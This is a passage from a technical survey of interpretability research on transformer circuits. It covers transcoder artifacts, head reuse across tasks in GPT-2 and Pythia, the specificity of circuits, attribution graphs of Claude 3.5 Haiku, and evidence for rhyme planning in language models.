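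Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in this way. They note that training encourages a transcoder to preserve information but not geometry, and give the helix as their example. They also note that an attribution graph explains a single prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but does not directly show how it computes x + y. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix by comparing many numbers at once.

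Addition is not a clean test of this explanation. The evidence for helices comes from GPT-J, Pythia and Llama, while the evidence for lookup tables comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, so some of the difference in findings could be due to differences between the models.

Greater-than allows a closer comparison, because researchers have studied it in GPT-2 small with and without transcoders. Hanna and colleagues examined individual MLP neurons. For each start year, these neurons lowered the scores of earlier years and raised those of later ones, which looks like a real comparison between two numbers. They also found related tasks that used the same circuit. The interpretability company Goodfire later repeated the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. They selected influential features using the prompt "The war lasted from the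 year 1711 to 17", then measured how each one affected the possible end years for about a hundred different start years:

| Feature | Start years it responds to | Effect on end years |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | No clear pattern | Raises years above 12, and especially those above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | Raises years from 10 to about 30 and lowers later ones |
| 349410 | Only 11 | Raises years around 11 |
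| 402486 | Below 27 | Raises early years and lowers late ones |
| 399423 | Odd years | Raises even years and lowers odd ones |

None of these features compares two numbers in general. The first promotes large numbers regardless of the start year, so it would support 62 as the end year of a war that began in 90. Feature 402486 works against the right answer in most cases, and the parity rule is unrelated to the task.

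If these features reflect the model, GPT-2 small solves greater-than with many crude rules that only look like a comparison when added together. If they reflect the tool, the transcoder has split a smooth comparison into small pieces. Lindsey and colleagues consider the second explanation likely for the narrow features. Goodfire also lists reasons for caution:

- All the features came from one prompt with the start year 11, so it is unsurprising that some respond only to years near 11.
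- The researchers chose by hand which features to describe.
- The method for measuring a feature's effect on the logits was designed for transformers and may not carry over to transcoders.
- The text that activates a feature most strongly sometimes contradicts its measured effect. Feature 349410, for instance, responds before small numbers in many kinds of text, not only after the year 11.

The standard measures of quality do not settle the question. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders do at least as well as sparse autoencoders, the usual method for finding features, on interpretability, sparsity and faithfulness to the original model. But a transcoder could do well on all three measures while still splitting one circular representation into ten separate features.

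The neuron studies give better evidence, because neurons are part of the model itself. For greater-than, they support the cleaner comparison that Hanna and colleagues described, so much of the narrowness that Goodfire found probably comes from the transcoder and the choice of prompt. For arithmetic, they support an ensemble of rules, since Nikankin and colleagues found the rules and tested them by ablation without a transcoder. A set of narrow features may therefore be real for one task but not for another.

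The parity rule is harder to explain as an artifact of the tool. A sparsity penalty might split one comparison into several narrower ones, but it would not produce a rule about odd and even numbers. The feature responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". It may be a general feature for opposites that happens to respond to odd years, much as the heads for factual recall promote "basketball" when the question is about a country.

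To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models seem to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as features for the actual rhyme. Here too, Lindsey and colleagues cannot yet tell whether the model combines these rough clues or the transcoder has split a single feature into several.

Goodfire suggests scoring features over many prompts, which might remove the irrelevant ones and leave a circuit closer to Hanna and colleagues' version. If rules that work only near one year remained, the choice of prompt could not explain them, but the sparsity penalty still could. Ruling out the penalty would require a different kind of substitute for the MLP blocks. Lindsey and colleagues propose training one to preserve the relationships between inputs, so that a circle in the model would remain a circle in the substitute.

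## Whether the same components recur across tasks and models

The parity rule in GPT-2 small and the helix in GPT-J each come from studying one kind of problem, and they matter more if something similar turns up elsewhere. A pattern can recur in three ways: one component may serve several tasks (component reuse), different components may do the same job (shared function), or components that do the same jobs may be connected in the same arrangement (shared wiring).

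### The same heads in two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task about coloured objects. Each prompt gives a solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Small does this task badly, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads.

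They first traced the IOI circuit again in the larger model and found all the types of head that Wang and colleagues had described. Unlike the negative movers in GPT-2 small, the one in GPT-2 Medium, head 19.1, attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers the score of that name, which is the wrong answer.

The same search on the coloured-objects task gave a similar circuit:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads at the question's "pencil" detect that the word has appeared before.
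2. Content gatherer heads carry information about the object in the question to the final token.
3. Mover heads attend from the final token to the three colours and copy the one they attend to most.

The main difference is in the second step, where inhibition heads in IOI steer the movers away from the wrong name, while content gatherers steer them towards the right colour. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to three random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%, which is normal for this model.

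Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the search. Of the 32 distinct heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) appear in both. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover appear only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers appear only in the other circuit. Two random sets of heads of the same sizes would share about two.

Random sets are an easy comparison, because some heads may contribute to almost any task. The researchers therefore also traced circuits for greater-than and for naming capital cities ("The capital of France is"):

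| Task | Heads in its circuit | MLP blocks in its circuit | Heads shared with IOI | Heads shared with coloured objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | 28 | Not searched | 25 | – |
| Greater-than | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Capital cities | 7 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Merullo and colleagues report that the circuits for two unrelated tasks overlap by 17% to 25% with those for indirect object identification (IOI) and coloured objects. These percentages count MLP blocks, which could not be shared because the searches on IOI and coloured objects covered only attention heads. Among heads alone, the overlap is 33% to 57%, compared with 89% (25 of 28) between IOI and coloured objects. The heads that recur in the unrelated tasks are induction heads and mover heads.

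The researchers picked the coloured-objects task because it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI. The 78% overlap therefore shows that two similar tasks can use mostly the same heads, but it is weak evidence of how common such reuse is.

### Repairing one circuit with knowledge of another

GPT-2 Medium always answered the coloured-objects question with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, inhibition heads help the model make this kind of choice. In the coloured-objects task, they were active but unhelpful because they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. Patching their outputs improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

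Merullo and colleagues then made these heads behave as they do in IOI. For each prompt, they fixed the attention of the three inhibition heads and the negative mover at the final token, splitting each head's attention equally between the two wrong colours. They let the rest of the model run as usual.

| Heads with fixed attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
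| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention did not turn any right answer into a wrong one.

The intervention is stronger evidence than the overlap, which shows only that the same heads matter in both tasks. If the inhibition heads steer the movers in general, changing what the inhibition heads attend to should also change what the movers attend to. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the movers' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among the heads that the researchers had not altered, those with the largest direct effect on the logits before the intervention tended to gain the most (rank correlation 0.69).

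The 93.7% does not measure what GPT-2 Medium can do by itself, because the researchers had to know the answer to point the heads at the wrong colours. The result for the negative mover is also less informative than that for the inhibition heads. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong answers was almost bound to help. The inhibition heads act mostly through the movers. One of them, 12.3, also lowers scores directly, but the researchers judged that effect too small to explain the improvement.

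The intervention is therefore evidence of shared wiring between the inhibition heads and the movers, but the unaltered model uses that wiring poorly on this task. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the inhibition heads, in layers 12 and 13, may act before the content gatherers, in layers 11 and 12, have finished identifying the object.

### The same jobs in different heads

Component reuse was harder to find in larger models. In a preliminary comparison, Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on IOI and the ten with the greatest direct effect on coloured objects. GPT-2 Large had five heads on both lists, and GPT-2 XL had none. However, four of GPT-2 XL's top ten IOI heads also behaved as movers on coloured objects, and a fifth behaved as a negative mover, though none of the five was in the top ten for that task. The researchers suggest that a larger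 model has more ways to reach the same result, so two tasks are less likely to depend on the same one. A list of ten also covers a smaller share of a larger model's heads, so it could miss reuse among lower-ranked heads.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found a similar pattern during training. They studied Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data, each saved at 154 points during training. They traced circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks: IOI, greater-than, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, and matching a verb to its subject. At each point they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, then scored the circuit's heads on tests for induction, succession, copying and copy suppression.

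Each type of head appeared after a similar amount of training in models of different sizes. Most models had induction heads after about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens and learned the greater-than task immediately afterward. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned indirect object identification (IOI). Copy-suppression heads developed over the same period, but their speed and strength varied more.

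Shared training data may explain this timing. If models first learn the skills that are useful most often, models trained on the same text should learn them in the same order. Tigges and colleagues point out that their results may not extend to models with other architectures or training.

The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, so a description of the circuit at 10 billion tokens would have been out of date by 50 billion. Head 5.9, its main replacement, lost the function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

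To test whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured three connections in the IOI circuit with path patching:

- from movers and copy-suppression heads to the logits
- from inhibition heads to movers
- from induction and duplicate-token heads to inhibition heads

For each of the three connections, they divided the effect of the heads of the expected types by the effect of all heads that could act at that point. This share was above 70% for the first connection and generally above 50% for the other two. All three shares stayed roughly level once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads swapped roles, and they were also high in the larger models.

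These results are good evidence for shared wiring within the Pythia family, because the measurements cover connections as well as the types of head present. They are less precise than they look, since a head needed to score only above 10% on the relevant test to count as a mover or copy-suppression head, and a share of 50% means that half of the effect comes from heads of no recognised type. The circuits also differed between model sizes, with duplicate-token heads in the larger models' circuits but not in Pythia 160M's.

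### Successor heads and other model families

Researchers can test for successor heads, which map "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "3" to "4", in any model family. Gould and colleagues defined a *succession score* in 2023, and Tigges and colleagues rebuilt it. The calculation is nearly the same as for the copy score of mover heads, except that the target is the next item in the series. The score is the share of numbers, days and months for which the head's weights would raise the correct successor more than any other item in the dataset.

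In the Pythia models, the total succession score of the heads in the greater-than circuit eventually fell, but performance did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads might have been performing the task, each with a larger effect.

The content gatherer heads in GPT-2 Medium may also share a function with heads in another model family. Merullo and colleagues named them after heads that Lieberum and colleagues had found in Chinchilla, because both kinds collect information at the final token, where it guides the mover heads. The two kinds are similar in role, but no common numerical test supports the match yet.

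The evidence that different model families share circuits is mixed. Gao and Gao found the same label-copying computation in models from three developers, but *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that the attention patterns behind indirect object identification (IOI) differ between models. Circuits with different structures can also do the same job.

### Consistency and specificity

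A component that appears in many circuits could be a reusable tool or something the model needs for any text. Ablation on a single task cannot distinguish these possibilities, because performance drops in both cases. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore ablated each task's circuit and measured the damage to other tasks.

The study covered five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about colours in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. Each task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% by attribution score on at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts.

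They then measured two properties:

- **Consistency** is how far the circuits for individual prompts agree. Li and Subramani calculate what share of each prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit, and average over prompts.
- **Specificity** is whether a circuit matters more to its own task than the circuits of other tasks do.

They express specificity as a gap in accuracy points:

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five circuits

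Suppose that ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and ablating another task's circuit lowers it by 65 points on average. The gap is 5 points. A gap near zero means that ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the addition circuit.

The researchers found circuits with EAP-IG and also with *relevance patching*, or RelP. RelP multiplies the same kind of activation difference by a modified gradient, which treats attention patterns and normalisation as fixed. They repeated everything with single MLP neurons as the units:

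| Unit | Method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Whole components are consistent but hardly specific, and neurons are the reverse. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. Sparse autoencoder features, which they tested only in Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like neurons.

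Circuit size explains part of the result for components. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% contains about 24 components. EAP-IG selected almost only MLP blocks for every task, so each circuit contained nearly all the model's MLP blocks and could hardly be specific to its task. Circuit size does not explain the result for the Llama and Qwen models, where the circuits had room for many heads and the gap under EAP-IG was still between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

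The two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, also disagreed about which components matter. Their scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task.

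This is a problem for any claim of component reuse that rests on overlap alone, because some of the overlap could come from a bias in the search method. Ablating a component-level RelP circuit also did only slightly more harm than ablating random components of the same types (11% of the original accuracy, compared with 56% for EAP-IG). The 5.4-point gap comes mainly from the two Gemma models, which each had a gap of about 13 points, while the gap in the other three models was close to zero.

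### Reusable machinery or too coarse a unit

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani used 16 prompts per task to examine where the heads attend from the final token.

Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call such a head an *attention sink*, and its role has little to do with any particular task. Head 15.18 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, often on the words that matter for the task. In addition problems, 34% goes to the digits, while 47% goes to the truth values in logic and 47% to the names in IOI. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, where it favours the answer letters of multiple-choice questions.

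Head 15.18 is consistent with the view that models learn general components and reuse them across tasks. A head that finds the important words in a prompt would be useful for both addition and IOI, and a low specificity gap would then indicate efficient reuse. When Li and Subramani kept only components that appeared for every prompt, ablating the ones shared by two tasks did the most damage on five of the six tasks. The exception was addition, where ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

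The MLP results fit the view that whole components are too coarse a unit to explain a task. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so ablating a whole block would damage two tasks that rely on it even if they used entirely different neurons. The neuron results support this, since ablating a circuit of neurons damaged its own task far more than others. Even a single head can carry different information for different tasks.

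Smaller units bring a different difficulty. In feature circuits for IOI in Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that appeared for at least half of the prompts, and the model still answered every question correctly. When they ablated each prompt's own most important features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

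Low consistency among small units, such as features, may not mean that the model lacks a common method. A mover head performs the same operation on "Mary" and "Anna", but the features for the two names may differ. Describing the circuit by its heads can therefore miss the content, while listing the features for one prompt can miss the shared operation.

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse, including the one on coloured objects, did not establish whether a shared component reflects a shared algorithm or is needed for every task. This objection applies to the 78% overlap. It is weaker against the intervention on the inhibition heads, which changed the movers' attention in the direction expected from the IOI circuit. Altering a component that every task needs would more likely have made the answers worse in general.

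No comparable experiment exists for the 14 MLP blocks, so their presence in all six circuits is not evidence that they do the same job in each. Editing one of these blocks to change a single behaviour will probably affect other behaviours too. Li and Subramani studied only models with up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers. They leave open whether larger models have enough capacity to give each task a circuit that is both consistent and specific.

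## Which patterns from GPT-2 reappear in attribution graphs of larger models

Attribution graphs use features as their units instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (released October 2024), and other groups have since applied the method to open models. The graphs make some of the GPT-2 motifs easy to find, but they leave out the part of the computation where mover and inhibition heads operate.

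### How researchers make an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* describes the method:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. Record its attention weights and normalisation divisors, and hold them fixed from then on.
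3. Measure the gap between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's version of it. Add the gap back as an *error node*, so that the substitute gives exactly the original model's output on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features that play similar roles, such as several that respond to "Texas", and label the groups by hand.
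7. Test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the contributions simply add up. The edge from a source feature to a target feature is

edge = a · w

where a is the source's activation and w is the total strength of the connection between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", while a "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.4. The two edges are 2.0 and 1.2. If an error node contributes −0.3, the target's total input is 2.9.

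Pruning also has to count indirect routes. Researchers take the sizes of the edges, scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and put them in a matrix A. They then calculate

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths with one node in between, A³ covers paths with two, and so on. With the default settings, pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

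An error node has no inputs, so researchers cannot trace a path back beyond it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder reconstructed MLP outputs with an average error of 21.7%. The joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reports that error nodes often make up so much of a graph that researchers cannot trace the important circuit.

Each graph describes one prompt, because the attention weights, error nodes and active features all change with the text. It is a hypothesis about the original model, which may reach the same output differently. *Circuit Tracing* compared the influence of one feature on another in the graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The original and replacement models responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers. Some agreement is automatic, because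 the usual intervention holds features in the altered layers to the values that the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs were satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its published examples come from that quarter. These examples can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is, and a pattern missing from them may still occur on prompts where the method failed.

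### Parallel routes to one answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features.

Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model output other state capitals instead. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the shortcut was not strong enough to keep the answer at "Austin".

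The joint review found both routes in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with two billion parameters. Its only evidence for Gemma is the graph, which is weaker evidence than the swap in Haiku, but the graph does show the pattern in a much smaller model from another developer.

GPT-2 small has parallel routes too, such as the two that supply information about the repeated name in the IOI circuit. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced the signals between heads in this circuit and also found redundant paths.

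The additive motif from factual recall also reappears. When Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, features for Jordan promote "basketball", and features that respond to the word "sport" promote sports in general. *Circuit Tracing* found the same two routes in a smaller 18-layer model. Suppressing either group of features greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected from the motif. Unlike the two routes to "Austin", which both lead to that specific answer, the "sport" route alone could not select basketball.

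In the Dallas graph, one node affects another both directly and through an intermediate, an arrangement systems biologists call a *feedforward loop*. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes circuit-motifs, a community-built tool that counts small wiring patterns like this in attribution graphs. Its developer, Michael Kenney, ran it on 99 graphs and compared each with 1,000 randomly rewired versions that kept the number of connections at each node and the forward direction of flow. All 99 graphs had more feedforward loops than expected by chance, by an average of 25.7 standard deviations. The overall pattern of counts was also similar across tasks, from arithmetic to creative writing.

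These results come from a forum post that was not peer reviewed. The task labels were coarse, and the comparison between models used only one prompt. The results also depended on the type of transcoder. Loops were the most over-represented pattern in graphs from transcoders that imitate one layer at a time, but simple chains narrowly overtook them in graphs from cross-layer transcoders. The count supports the view that parallel routes are common, but it is not evidence for movers or suppression, because three connected nodes can form a loop whatever each one does.

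### Inhibition between features

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it cannot find a record of him. The name does not belong to a known athlete. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball".

The graphs suggest that declining to answer is the default. A group of "can't answer" features receives input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, and from features for unfamiliar names. Jordan's name activates features for known people and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" group.

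Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested this in both directions. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce a word such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism may explain a real error. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name but could not recall a paper by him. Strongly inhibiting these features led the model to decline. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions needed activations far above their normal level. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

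This circuit and the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small both work by inhibition, but S-inhibition heads change where later heads attend, while in the Haiku circuit one group of features lowers the activation of another. The outcome in Haiku is a choice between answering and declining, whereas IOI requires a choice between two names. The Haiku result therefore does not replicate S-inhibition, and an attribution graph with fixed attention could not show S-inhibition in any case.

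Important inhibitory connections are hard to see even when they run directly between features. A graph contains only active features, so it omits any feature that inhibition has switched off completely. On the Jordan question, for example, some of the "can't answer" features were inactive, and the researchers knew to look for them only because they had already studied the Batkin question. *Circuit Tracing* also acknowledges that attribution methods generally handle inhibition poorly.

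### Features that lower a likely answer

In the Dallas graph, some late features promote "Austin", while another late feature lowers its score when the model is about to output it. Similarly, a feature for "rabbit" in a rhyming poem lowers the score of "rabbit" when the model is about to output it, but also raises the scores of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues often saw such features in the last layers and suspect that they reduce the model's confidence.

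This resembles the suppression in GPT-2 small, but it matches neither of the mechanisms researchers have identified there. Head 10.7 suppresses words that appear earlier in the text, but "Austin" does not appear in the prompt. Entropy neurons shrink all the logits together, whereas these features act on particular words. The evidence is also weaker, since it consists of when the features are active and which words' logits they lower. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know exactly what the features do or why they are prominent only in late layers.

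### Movers and the attention that graphs leave out

Suppose Haiku gets a multiple-choice question asking what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The attribution graph for its answer has an edge from features on the letter "B" in the question to the output "B". This shows that attention heads copied the letter, as a mover head would. The graph doesn't explain why they attended to B instead of A or C, which is what determines the answer.

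Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to include this step. If the residual stream at both the query and the key position is a sum of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ a_f · a_g · (v_f W_QK v_g) + bias and error terms

Here f is a feature at the query position, g is a feature at the key position, a is a feature's activation, v is its direction, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a "needs a correct answer" feature has an activation of 2, a "correct answer" feature on option B has an activation of 3, and the term in brackets is 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the head's score for option B.

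The researchers also had to work out which heads carried each edge. In the original graphs, an edge can pass through heads in several layers, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of layers it spans. To solve this, they trained a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, this makes effects through the MLP blocks nonlinear, so those edges are harder to interpret and more specific to the prompt.

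In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features, to some extent regardless of the query and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Moving these features from option B to another option changed the model's answer. Lieberum and colleagues had found a similar process in Chinchilla's content gatherers and correct letter heads. How Haiku determines which option is correct remains unclear, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

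The extended method also found the two parts of an induction circuit. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Heads first copy information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", as a previous-token head would. Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". The main matches were broader than in the random-token tests, since the heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the phrase was "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads also matched "Mary" with features for the token after "Mary", as induction heads do on random tokens.

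To test this account, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features where the heads read their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed. They suggest that heads in later layers normally start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, which would be an instance of the Hydra effect. They did not study this compensation further.

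Movers therefore reappear in Haiku as heads that select a source and copy from it, but the selection uses richer information than in the IOI circuit. In many of the pruned graphs, the earlier tokens have features only in early layers, while the final token has features in all layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues infer that attention often moves the needed information to the final position early, and the remaining computation happens there. This timing is closer to that of the greater-than circuit than to that of the IOI circuit, where the name movers act near the end of the model.

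Inhibition through attention is still hard to detect. Softmax makes positions compete, so a head may attend to one word because something lowered its score for another. The extended method calculates these negative contributions, but researchers have to look for the important ones by hand.

Open tools have begun to cover attention too. The circuit-tracer library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) supports models with up to 14 billion parameters but holds attention fixed. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues added graphs from the OpenMOSS group's "complete replacement models" to Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs. These models replace both the attention layers and the MLP blocks with sparse, interpretable units. Each attention unit comes with the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another. The published version covers Qwen3-1.7B and uses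 the Dallas prompt as its example.

Knowing why a head attended on one prompt does not tell us what it usually does. Kamath and colleagues named heads by what they did on the prompt under study and did not expect them to do only that on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool for inspecting individual heads in large models across the full range of text, which could help check such labels.

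### One circuit in three languages

Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete "the opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The attribution graphs for the three prompts share most of their central features. Of the 27 features that the researchers labelled as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Other features track the language of the text and select the word for "large" in that language.

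When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. This is component reuse at the level of features, supported by an intervention. However, the intervention required six times the features' normal activation, and only 10 of the 27 features survived pruning in all three graphs.

Kamath and colleagues traced the step from "small" to "large" to a limited set of attention heads. When they inhibited the "opposite" features that those heads read as queries, the model produced French words close in meaning to "small". These heads turn one word into a related one, as successor heads do, but nobody has yet defined a score for them like the one for succession.

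### Heads that check a statement

Some patterns in Haiku have no counterpart in the GPT-2 circuits. When the model judges whether a banana is yellow, some heads, which Kamath and colleagues call *concordance heads*, attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, while *discordance heads* do so if they don't. The model does not seem to recall the fruit's colour first and then compare.

Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either type could also reverse the answer. The same heads appeared to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without the model first computing the sum. Researchers who look only for components that calculate an answer would miss this way of verifying one.

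### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the graph to show the rhyme forming at the end of that line.

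In 25 poems chosen at random, the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The "rabbit" features also influenced "like" in the middle of the line, and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some planned words.

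In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) later proposed a definition of planning with two conditions and tested both in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the representation also shapes the words before it so that they lead up to it.

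The simplest test was whether a model chose "a" or "an" correctly. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that expects "accountant" should write "an". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an".

When the researchers switched the planning features off, "an" became less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely where the model had been wrong. The interventions had almost no effect on "a", the more common answer. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, which suggests that most of the influence passed through the features for the article, rather than an "accountant" feature raising the score of "an" directly.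 The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had the same mechanism, but far fewer planning features were active on the "an" cases they got wrong.

The 14-billion-parameter model handled couplets differently from Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen gave it 985 first lines, and it completed about 60% with a true rhyme. It wrote most of the second line without much planning. Near the end of that line, features for the approaching line end directed attention heads back to the end of the first line, and the heads brought the rhyming sound forward. This is closer to the old pattern of using attention to fetch information when it is needed than to choosing a word in advance.

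To test for planning, researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. If the models also planned backward, the second line they wrote under this steering should make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original second line does. The researchers removed the last word from both versions and steered the models towards the new rhyme. The models reached it about equally often from each, so this test found no sign of backward planning. In a few couplets, the largest models did have features for a specific word in advance, such as "night" before "in the night", so some planning over a few words may be developing.

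Haiku might plan further ahead than the Qwen models because it is more capable, but the studies also applied different standards. The evidence for backward planning in Haiku is that altering features changed the wording of particular lines. Hanna and Ameisen found changed wording in Qwen too, but showed that this is not enough to establish backward planning. Running their stricter test on Haiku would show how much of the difference between the models is real.

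*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also links the signal to model size, using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the rhyming word from a model's activations. In Gemma-3, the advantage of probing at the line break over probing at the next word grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with larger models planning more, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. For example, Hanna and Ameisen note that a probe could predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the task needs no planning.

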